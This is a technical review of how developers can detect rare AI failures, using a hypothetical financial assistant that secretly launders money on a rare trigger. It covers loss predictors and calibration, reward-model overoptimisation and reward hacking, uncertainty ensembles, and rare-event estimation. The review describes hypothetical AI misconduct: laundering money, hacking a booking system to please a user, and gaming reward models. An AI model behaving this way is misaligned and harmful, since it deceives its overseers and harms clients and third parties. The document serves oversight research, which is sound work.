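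Suppose the assistant gives every client a 5% chance of having illicit funds. Its self-estimate of expected loss is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for every client. This is right for nearly all of them, but in one group, perhaps a particular line of business, the true rate is 60%. The expected loss there is 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.5425, more than eleven times the self-estimate.

Gollakota and colleagues measure a loss predictor by its advantage, which is the average squared error of the self-estimate minus the average squared error of the loss predictor. A predictor that learned to output 0.5425 for this group would correct an error of 0.495, which would lower the squared error within the group by 0.495², or about 0.245. If the group makes up one client in 10,000, then averaged over all clients, the advantage is only about 0.0000245.

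### Beating the self-estimate means finding a miscalibrated group

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates. For example, of the clients it gives a 5% chance of having illicit funds, 5% do. This is a weak requirement, since a predictor can meet it by giving everyone the average rate (*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, 2025). The assistant does nearly that, and it is almost perfectly calibrated overall because the group is so small.

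Multicalibration is stricter because it also requires the probabilities to match the observed rates within many groups. Gollakota and colleagues define it with a collection of weight functions c, each of which gives every input a weight between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of the average of (y − p) × c, over all c in the collection. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the average is the group's share of all inputs multiplied by the gap between the true rate and p. For the assistant's problem group, this is 0.0001 × 0.55, or 0.000055.

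Their main theorem bounds the multicalibration error for a given class of loss predictors and a matching collection of weight functions. The error is at least half the best advantage in that class, and at most the square root of the best advantage in a slightly larger class that also contains mixtures of each predictor with the self-estimate. A loss predictor can therefore beat the self-estimate only if the model is miscalibrated on some group that the predictor can pick out, and any such miscalibration that shows up in the loss makes it possible to build a loss predictor that beats the self-estimate.

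The proof uses the fact that, for a proper loss, the actual loss minus the self-estimate equals (y − p) × H′(p), where H′ is the slope of H. The self-estimate's errors are therefore the model's errors scaled by H′(p). A loss predictor can achieve a lower average squared error than the self-estimate only if its departures from the self-estimate correlate with the self-estimate's errors. Multiplying those departures by H′(p) gives the weight function that exposes the miscalibration. Conversely, if a weight function of this form exposes an error of size β, shifting the self-estimate by β times the corresponding departures lowers the average squared error by at least β².

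The squaring makes the theorem much less informative about rare groups. The weight function from the assistant's loss predictor reveals an error of 0.0000245. For an error of that size, the theorem guarantees an advantage of only about 0.0000000006. The real advantage is about 40,000 times larger, because the whole error is in one small group where the correction is large. Developers can infer from the equivalence that a better loss predictor exists, but can infer little about how easily they will find it.

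A loss predictor also has a blind spot where H′(p) = 0. For the squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.5. A model that predicts 50% incurs a loss of 0.25 whether y is 0 or 1, so no loss predictor can improve on its self-estimate of 0.25, even if every client in the group is a criminal. The problem hardly arises at p = 0.05, where H′(p) is 0.9. Gollakota and colleagues suggest training predictors for a few losses with blind spots at different values of p.

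### Extra information

The failures a loss predictor can detect depend on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues arrange loss predictors by their inputs and match each kind to a failure it can expose.

| Loss predictor | What it sees | What an advantage reveals | In the hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | The model's output p | Miscalibration | Only that the overall rate is 5.0055%, not 5% |
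| Input-aware | p and the model's inputs | Miscalibration in groups that the inputs define | The line of business with a 60% rate |
| Representation-aware, internal | Also the features the model computes | Miscalibration in groups that those features define | A pattern the assistant computes but does not use in setting p |
| Representation-aware, external | Also information the model did not compute, such as an expert's notes | Miscalibration in groups that the new information defines | A link between clients that appears only in another bank's records |

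The prediction-only version is nearly useless here because every client has the same p, so it must predict the same loss for all of them. Its best possible advantage is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, a ten-thousandth of what the input-aware version can achieve.

Reading the model's internal features can help a small loss predictor that might not be able to compute them itself, though they contain no information beyond what is in the input. A predictor as powerful as the model could compute them from the input, so it gains less from reading them. External information can help even a powerful predictor, because it can include facts that cannot be computed from the input. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that screens X-rays with a network trained elsewhere. The hospital has its patients' histories and its doctors' observations, and even a simple loss predictor with access to these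 could find groups on which the network makes errors.

A loss predictor with the same information as the assistant is most useful as an audit. If it predicts the loss better than the assistant's own estimate does, the assistant has a flaw, and earlier work on multicalibration shows how to use the predictor to improve the assistant's probabilities. Once the company makes that correction, the predictor loses that advantage. A permanent monitor needs something the assistant lacks, such as outside records, more computation or labels from a better judge.

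The theorem cannot replace the better judge, because it compares the model and the loss predictor on the same outcome y. If y records only whether each transaction passed the company's check, the assistant's estimates of which transactions will pass may be perfectly multicalibrated while it launders money. No loss predictor would then have any advantage over those estimates, and the company would be wrong to conclude from this that the assistant was behaving well.

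### What happens with real data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two public datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They used six families of model, from simple decision trees to neural networks, and trained four kinds of loss predictor to predict squared loss from the models' inputs and outputs. They measured calibration within groups defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, with 13 groups in one dataset and 15 in the other, and took the worst group's error as the multicalibration error.

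Every kind of loss predictor improved more on the model's self-estimate when the model had a larger multicalibration error. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes models, which were poorly calibrated overall, the gains were also larger in the worse-calibrated groups. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the gains were negligible even within groups. These results support the theorem and suggest that a loss predictor adds little to a well-trained model. They are weaker evidence about rare triggers, because nobody had planted a tiny group with badly wrong self-estimates for the predictors to find.

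Image classifiers left more room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot tracked the loss predictor's advantage during training on three sets of images. The advantage stayed roughly the same on the set with ten kinds of object. On the sets with 100 kinds of object and 196 models of car, it grew substantially for ordinary classifiers but not for ensembles, which average the outputs of five separately trained networks. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the ensembles' confidence already reflects how likely they are to be right. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because they plotted the change in advantage since the first round of training, and the predictor could have had a steady advantage over the ensembles from that point.

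Recalibration is a simpler fix, but it would not help the investigator. Developers often recalibrate a model by mapping its confidence scores to more accurate ones, for example by turning every 90% into 80%. If the mapping preserves order, the list of accounts from most to least suspicious stays the same, and an investigator who can examine only the top fifty gets the same fifty as before. To change the list, the company needs a score that draws on more than the model's stated confidence.

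### Language models and agents

The theory applies less directly to an AI assistant than to a credit model. Gollakota and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no outcomes. Their extension to other losses requires that the model could not lower its loss by any fixed substitution among its outputs, such as answering "dog" whenever it would have said "cat". An assistant that arranges transfers also does not attach to each one a probability that it is criminal. Someone has to ask for that estimate, and *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' stated confidence as an inconsistent and overoptimistic guide to whether they are right. In its tests of 12 models on 38 tasks, asking a model to rate the effort a task required gave less overoptimistic estimates.

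A predictor with access to a model's track record does considerably better than the model's own estimate. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on eight models' graded answers to exam questions. They compared its scores with each model's own probability that its answer was correct, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Google's Gemma3-27B, the model's own probability reached 0.707 and the trained predictor reached 0.865. A predictor trained only on Gemma's answers reached 0.811, so other models' mistakes helped predict Gemma's.

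Another model could predict a model's mistakes about as well as the model itself could. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and it was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model, reached 78.2% when trained to predict the same thing about Llama. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden self-knowledge in models' internal activity. On standard tests, reading a model's own activity gave no advantage over reading another model's. On questions where the models disagreed, it gave an advantage for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. Internal activity may be more useful for other purposes, such as finding an unusual cause behind a good score, but an outside observer with good records predicts plain mistakes nearly as well.

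That is encouraging for a company that does not want to rely on the assistant's self-reports. But all these experiments had an answer key, and the mistakes were common. Gemma got about one exam question in five wrong, so 10,000 graded answers contained about 2,000 mistakes. Xiao and colleagues' predictor also generalised less well to new kinds of question than to new models. They could restore its calibration with 5% of the new data, but a company that has not yet found a laundering case has no examples of one to recalibrate with.

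A failure predictor can also score well just by recognising which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that monitor an AI agent and predict whether it will fail. Published AUROCs for such systems are often between 0.85 and 0.94. In one of the paper's examples, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one of them nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the agent's work and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

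The same thing happened at a larger scale. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only task difficulty scored 0.945 overall but 0.5 within a task. Systems that used the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, though their scores improved later in the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that stopping an agent early would save resources only if the within-task score were roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

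For the laundering assistant, knowing which clients are risky would be enough to decide whose accounts the investigator should open, but not whether to halt a particular transfer, because risky clients also make legitimate payments such as rent. The company should test its predictor separately for each decision.

### When the group is rare

The advantage of 0.0000245 is the loss predictor's training incentive, and it is slightly smaller than the assistant's own incentive was. The assistant would have lowered its average squared loss by 0.0001 × 0.55², or about 0.00003, by estimating 60% for the group instead of 5%. If that was too small an incentive for the assistant to learn the group's true rate, there is little reason to expect a loss predictor of similar design, trained on similar data, to succeed. For a group of one in a million, as rare as the laundering requests, both figures are a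 hundred times smaller.

Suppose a trusted weaker model, much cheaper than the investigator, has correctly labelled 100,000 clients. About ten of them belong to the group, and six of those ten have illicit funds. Another 5,000 clients with illicit funds are spread through the rest of the data. The loss predictor's task is difficult because it has to detect that six of about 5,000 high losses have something in common.

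A learned loss predictor will also find patterns that are due to chance. In a group of ten clients whose true rate is 5%, six or more will have illicit funds by chance about 2.7 times in a million. That risk is negligible for a group chosen in advance, but a flexible predictor can in effect search a million groups of ten, and would then find two or three that look as bad as the real high-risk group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* makes the general point that the available data and computation determine which groups a predictor can cover.

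The simplest remedy is reweighting, which means counting some examples more heavily in training. Rabanser and Papernot list a form of it among the remedies for distribution shift. If the company counted each client in the group 1,000 times, the group would make up about an eleventh of the weighted data, and the gain from learning its true loss would rise from 0.0000245 to about 0.022. But the company would need to know which clients to reweight. If it gave more weight to every high loss, each of the 5,000 ordinary cases would gain as much weight as each of the six in the group. Reweighting also adds no new evidence. With ten clients, an estimate of the group's rate would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell 60% from 5% but not to tell apart rates that are closer together.

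Targeted labelling does produce new evidence. The company could investigate ten more clients from each group that looks bad. About six of the ten would turn out to have illicit funds in the real group, compared with probably none or one in a group that looked bad by chance. With four candidate groups, this would take one investigator 40 weeks.

The company could also follow Yoo and Kweon and send the clients with the highest predicted losses for labelling, retrain the predictor, and repeat. An investigator who picked clients at random would take 10,000 weeks on average, or about 190 years, to reach the first member of the group. If even a crude predictor put the whole group in the top 1% of its list, one in every hundred clients in that 1% would belong to the group, and the wait would fall to about two years. The gain depends entirely on that early ranking. If nothing in the labelled data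 resembles the group, nothing would lead the predictor to rank its members highly, and each round of labelling would go to other clients.

Labelling the highest-ranked cases also tends to select many similar ones. Yoo and Kweon reduced the overlap by choosing from a random subset of 10,000 images in each round, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how varied the chosen examples are. A more serious problem is that the company learns nothing about the clients it ranks low, and a group that the labels have never captured would be among them. To learn about these clients, the company would have to reserve some of the investigator's time for accounts drawn at random from the bottom of the list. Even if the investigator spent a whole year on such accounts and found no laundering in 50 investigations, that would only put an upper limit of about 6% on the rate among them.

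## Does a reward model stay accurate on rare inputs and under optimisation?

An investigator who needs a week per account can't score every output, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate faster human judges. The company could train the assistant to earn high scores from this model, or it could leave the assistant unchanged and send the lowest-scoring outputs to the investigator. Errors on rare inputs matter for both uses, but they do far more damage when the assistant is trained to earn high scores.

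### Learning from comparisons

Developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. The standard Bradley-Terry model converts the reward model's scores into a probability of preference:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the request and r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

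The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to every score for one request therefore changes none of the probabilities. This is harmless when the company compares two plans for one client, but when it sorts thousands of clients by score, the arbitrary constants could move a launderer far down the list of suspects. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Even then, a score describes a plan only relative to other plans for the same request. If all the plans that raters compared for a client were versions of the same scheme, their scores would centre on zero, just like an honest client's.

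The comparisons can also favour harmful behaviour when raters don't see the harm. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and approves. A reward model trained on such approvals learns to score the hack highly. It would learn to score laundering highly too if raters saw a satisfied client and accurate figures.

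### Low average error and regret

A rare mistake barely changes a reward model's average error, just as rare laundering barely changes the assistant's average loss. Suppose the reward model scores plans from 0 to 1 and gives laundering a 1 where the raters would give a 0. If one request in a million involves laundering, this mistake adds 0.000001 to the average squared error.

Researchers measure the damage such errors can do by regret, the true reward a company loses by relying on an imperfect reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines regret for a single request as J(π*) − J(π̂), where J is a policy's average true reward, π* is a good policy used for comparison, and π̂ is the policy the company ends up with.

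Their lower bound depends on the reward model's average squared error on outputs from the original model, ε², and on coverage, C, which measures how unusual the good policy's outputs are for the original model. If the good policy always gives one particular answer, and the original model gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000. Huang and colleagues assume that the company can draw outputs from the original model and see their probabilities and scores, but not their true rewards. They prove that, for any method of choosing outputs under these conditions and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case where the regret is at least ¼ × √(C × ε²).

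For the assistant, suppose the reward model's typical error is 0.01, so ε² is 0.0001. With C = 10,000, the regret can be at least ¼ × √1, or 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. A plan that the assistant proposes once in 10,000 attempts adds at most 0.0001 to the average squared error, even if the reward model misjudges it completely. The company therefore can't tell from the low average error whether the plan is excellent or criminal. If it always accepts the plan, it may be accepting a criminal one, and if it always rejects the plan, it may be rejecting an excellent one.

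This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show that ordinary reward models come near it. Huang and colleagues also give a selection method whose regret stays within a constant multiple of √(C × ε²), so a low enough error guarantees low regret. But to bring √(C × ε²) down to 0.01 in the example, the company would have to cut the typical error from 0.01 to 0.0001.

### Errors that selection finds

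If clients who launder money arrive by chance, the harm can occur only as often as they arrive, however badly the reward model misjudges it. Choosing outputs by their scores can make the harm more frequent than this, because it favours harmful outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N candidate answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the plans the assistant writes for an ordinary client is a scheme to conceal something, and that the reward model scores any such scheme above every lawful plan. The chance that the reward model picks a concealing scheme is then 1 − 0.999^N.

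| Candidates per request | Chance of choosing an overrated plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The reward model and its average error are the same in every row. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so the average squared error on the chosen outputs can be up to N times as large as on ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret can grow in proportion to √(N × ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. But more candidates also improve the company's chance of finding a good plan, so some intermediate N is best. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the best N, especially for each request separately.

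Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this trade-off carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the true scores. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. As they selected more strongly for a smaller model's score, the true score rose at first and then fell.

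Gao and colleagues plotted the scores against the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output distribution has moved from the original model's. For best-of-N, this divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. The true score followed d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

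Training on more comparisons delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true score they could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that held exactly, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square-root formula.

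Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let a model's drift grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This advice is useful for protecting average quality but much weaker against rare crimes, because the true score in their experiments was the average score from another, larger reward model. One disastrous plan in a million would hardly change that average, and a plan that the larger model also scored highly would raise it.

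### Penalties for drifting

When developers train a model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no better than stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the penalty can fail completely in some conditions.

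The reward model's score is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The effect of optimisation depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The original model then produces an output overrated by more than 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A new policy could raise this to once in 1,000 attempts and leave everything else almost unchanged. The average score would rise by more than 1 (0.001 × 1,000 = 1), while the KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.013.

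More extreme errors make the penalty even smaller. If the policy produces outputs overrated by more than a million once in a million attempts, the average score again rises by more than 1, but the KL divergence is below 0.00003. A policy can therefore have a high score and a tiny penalty while behaving like the original model on 999,999 attempts out of a million. The true value of the remaining output is undetermined, so that output may be useless rather than harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies earn an arbitrarily high score with no more true value than the original model. They do not prove that training will find such a policy.

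Their experiments are mildly reassuring. The scores of two openly available reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and the best text found in a search for extreme scores reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. But the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors are not independent in practice, and that this could explain why true scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

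Developers could cap the scores, which rules out the heavy-tailed construction. Kwa and colleagues point out that this has a drawback for a stock-trading agent, because financial returns are heavy-tailed and a cap removes the incentive to consider huge gains and losses. For the financial assistant, a capped penalty might be no higher for a large laundering scheme than for a serious arithmetic mistake.

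Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that an agent pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe while random behaviour is safe. An agent that acts at random in a company's software is unlikely to do much harm, because serious harm takes skill. Their agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible score, which is much stronger optimisation than picking the best of 1,000 candidates. They also find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

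### Disagreement as a warning

Ordinary reward models output a score with no estimate of its uncertainty. With such an estimate, the company could discount an unreliable score or ask for an investigation. One way to get an estimate is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. The largest models predicted human preferences correctly about 71% of the time for summaries and 69% for helpful conversation. On data like the training data, accuracy varied little across the 25 models, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. The models disagreed much more about which outputs were best. When two reward models with different pre-training scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half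 the time. Training a language model to score highly on one reward model widened the disagreement, so disagreement was greatest where errors were most likely.

Ensembles also gave better results than single reward models. For summaries, best-of-N with a single reward model beat the original language model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared pre-training, and 90% with one whose members were pre-trained separately. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences, so it might have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but a language model not trained on those preferences also rated the ensembles higher.

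But every member of the ensemble shared some errors. After training against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human data, where people had preferred answers with lists no more often than they had rejected them. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Every member gave these changes high scores, so there was little disagreement to reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same mistaken pattern.

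Pre-training each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys ensembles that need less, whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added weights. It cites evidence that the added weights protect better against reward hacking. But the members still share their pre-training, which made ensembles less effective in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

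A Bayesian reward model uses many settings of its weights, each with a probability based on how well it fits the comparisons. The spread of the scores that these settings give an output measures the model's uncertainty. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers use approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this method may have the same weakness as an ensemble because it doesn't account for distance from the training data, though they did not test it.

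Some recent methods use uncertainty about the reward during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of plausible scores, and treats a wide range as a warning. The width is a learned prediction, so it could also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces each reward in proportion to its estimated uncertainty. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds, which are too simple to show how the method would work for a financial assistant.

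### Distance from familiar outputs

Measuring how far an output is from familiar ones could reveal errors that all members of an ensemble share. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on a language model's typical answers. The network's predictions were less accurate on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score.

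This network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but was also tested on harder mathematics and on varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 candidates.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
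| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The reward model's accuracy on BigBench-Hard peaked at 17.3%, then fell to 1.7% as the number of candidates increased. On the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This is strong evidence that an answer's distance from typical answers can expose errors caused by selection, at least when typical answers are often correct.

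The method penalises unusual answers whether or not they are harmful. An honest client with unusual circumstances may need an unusual plan, which would lose points, while a laundering scheme that the assistant proposes regularly would lose very few.

Huang and colleagues limit how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the original model, instead of scoring the uncertainty of each answer. The company sets this limit separately from the number of candidates, whereas in best-of-N the limit is N and rises with every extra candidate. Generating more candidates with their method therefore cannot push the regret past a fixed bound. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative in practice because it also holds back unusual answers that are better.

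### Confidence in unscored harm

For a company worried about laundering, these methods are most useful against kinds of harm that the comparisons did not sample. A new kind of client may produce plans unlike any in the comparisons, and the reward models in an ensemble may score those plans differently. But the methods work only if the reward model processes the plans differently from ordinary ones. A laundering scheme can consist entirely of ordinary transfers, and if the reward model does not represent the pattern across them, its internal activity may look ordinary too.

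Uncertainty estimates may miss unscored harm, because they measure doubt about what the raters would prefer, and there may be none. Suppose the company's data contains 500 comparisons between a laundering plan and a lawful one, and the raters preferred the laundering plan every time. Every member of an ensemble would learn to score such plans highly. A Bayesian reward model would become more certain of the high score as the examples accumulated, and a distance-based detector would not flag the plans because they would be close to the training data. Another 5,000 such comparisons would lower all three uncertainty estimates.

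The result changes if some raters notice the crime. If the lawful plan wins one comparison in five, the best-fitting lead for the laundering plan is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. The members of an ensemble trained on enough of these comparisons could agree closely on that lead, so checking for disagreement between them would still miss the crime, but the raters' split votes would point to it. The company should therefore keep each rater's votes and send contested plans to the investigator, even when the ensemble's members give them similar scores.

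Collecting new comparisons during training can correct the endless lists if raters dislike them, but it can't correct laundering that no rater recognises. The investigator would still have to examine some plans with high scores and low uncertainty, because a flag based on uncertainty would never select them.

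## How can the rate of a failure too rare for testing be estimated?

A test that finds no laundering only gives an upper bound on the laundering rate, so the company still can't tell whether the assistant launders money once in a million requests or once in a trillion. Low probability estimation is the attempt to distinguish such rates when the failure is too rare to appear in a sample.

The quantity to estimate is

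P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

Here M is the model, M(x) is its output on input x, C is the catastrophe detector, and D is a distribution over inputs, such as the company's real mix of client requests. Even a perfect estimate leaves out any laundering that C fails to recognise, so these methods are for harm that people could identify but have not yet seen.

C can be precise even when the harm is hard to define. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes faulty code. C could be a second language model that reads the code, reasons about whether it contains bugs and answers yes or no. Once the developers have specified M, C and D, the failure rate is a definite number. The difficulty is calculating it with far fewer runs than it would take to see a failure.

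### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests the model on a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of an input under D and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, then

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = the average of C(M(x)) × p(x)/q(x), for x drawn from q.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) reduces the weight of inputs that the new distribution makes more common. The estimate is correct on average if every failing input that can occur under D can also occur under q.

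Suppose the assistant launders money only when a request has three particular details, each of which appears independently in 1% of requests. The true rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. The company generates 1,000 test requests in which each detail appears half the time. About 125 of them have all three details, and each of these has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The estimate is therefore 125 × 0.000008/1,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 8%. The company would need about 140 million ordinary requests to get an equally accurate estimate.

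This worked because the company chose the right details to make more common. Suppose an equally rare combination of three other details also sets off laundering, and the test requests contain those details at their usual rate. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 requests includes this second combination is about 0.1%. The company would almost always report a rate of one in a million when the true rate was two in a million, and it couldn't detect the mistake from the results.

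In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described the ideal distribution for importance sampling as one that makes all failures more common by the same factor. A search that concentrates on a tiny subset of failures can give other failures very large weights, which make the estimate erratic. Estimating the rate therefore requires a representative set of failures, whereas a red team needs to find only one. Both tasks still depend on finding inputs that make the model fail. If nobody can find one, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero.

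### Extending the curve

Tail extrapolation can work even when testing produces no failures, because it uses information about how close the model came to failing. A language model usually picks its output partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first attempt might get a harmful one on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measured this probability for a small set of prompts and used the highest values to forecast the maximum in a much larger set.

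They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithms of their rarity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like the worst flood in a century, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores. If the line holds, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

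For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. With this tenfold step in rarity, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each of the next two tenfold steps, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1. The developers would forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although the worst of their 1,000 test prompts did so only 0.01% of the time.

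Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on prompts that asked for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, averaged 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

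Individual errors varied widely around the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The larger test sets gave better results. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so they were less likely to give developers false confidence.

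They also forecast how often a prompt would exceed a given elicitation probability when no such prompt had appeared in the test. Here the advantage over the bell curve was much larger, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude compared with 3.3 to 4.0. Slightly misjudging how fast the highest scores rise leads to a huge error in the number of prompts needed to reach a given score.

Another forecast was the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to produce one. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

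Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be calculated from a language model's output probabilities without repeated sampling. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key word. The highest values still often lay close to a straight line. The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Their forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But multiple-choice answers may not reliably predict what a model does in longer tasks.

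The method has been checked only on sets with at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test sets, and Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of prompt. They think forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation. That is plausible for a risk that rises smoothly, such as the chance that a persistent user gets past a model's refusals.

It is much less plausible for a trigger that works like a switch. The assistant might have almost no chance of laundering money for an ordinary client and a 90% chance for a client with all three details. If the 1,000 test requests include no such client, the ten highest scores come from other weaknesses, such as ambiguous instructions, and the line through them contains no information about the trigger, however well it fits.

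### Following a distribution through the network

In principle, the network's weights could reveal the switch even if no test input sets it off. The Alignment Research Center proposes calculating how the whole distribution D changes as it passes through the network, instead of following individual inputs. The proposal assumes C is also a neural network, so that M and C together form one larger network that outputs 0 or 1. The method approximates the distribution of activity in the first layer, uses this to approximate the distribution in the second, and so on through the last layer. The estimate is the probability of a 1 in the approximate output distribution.

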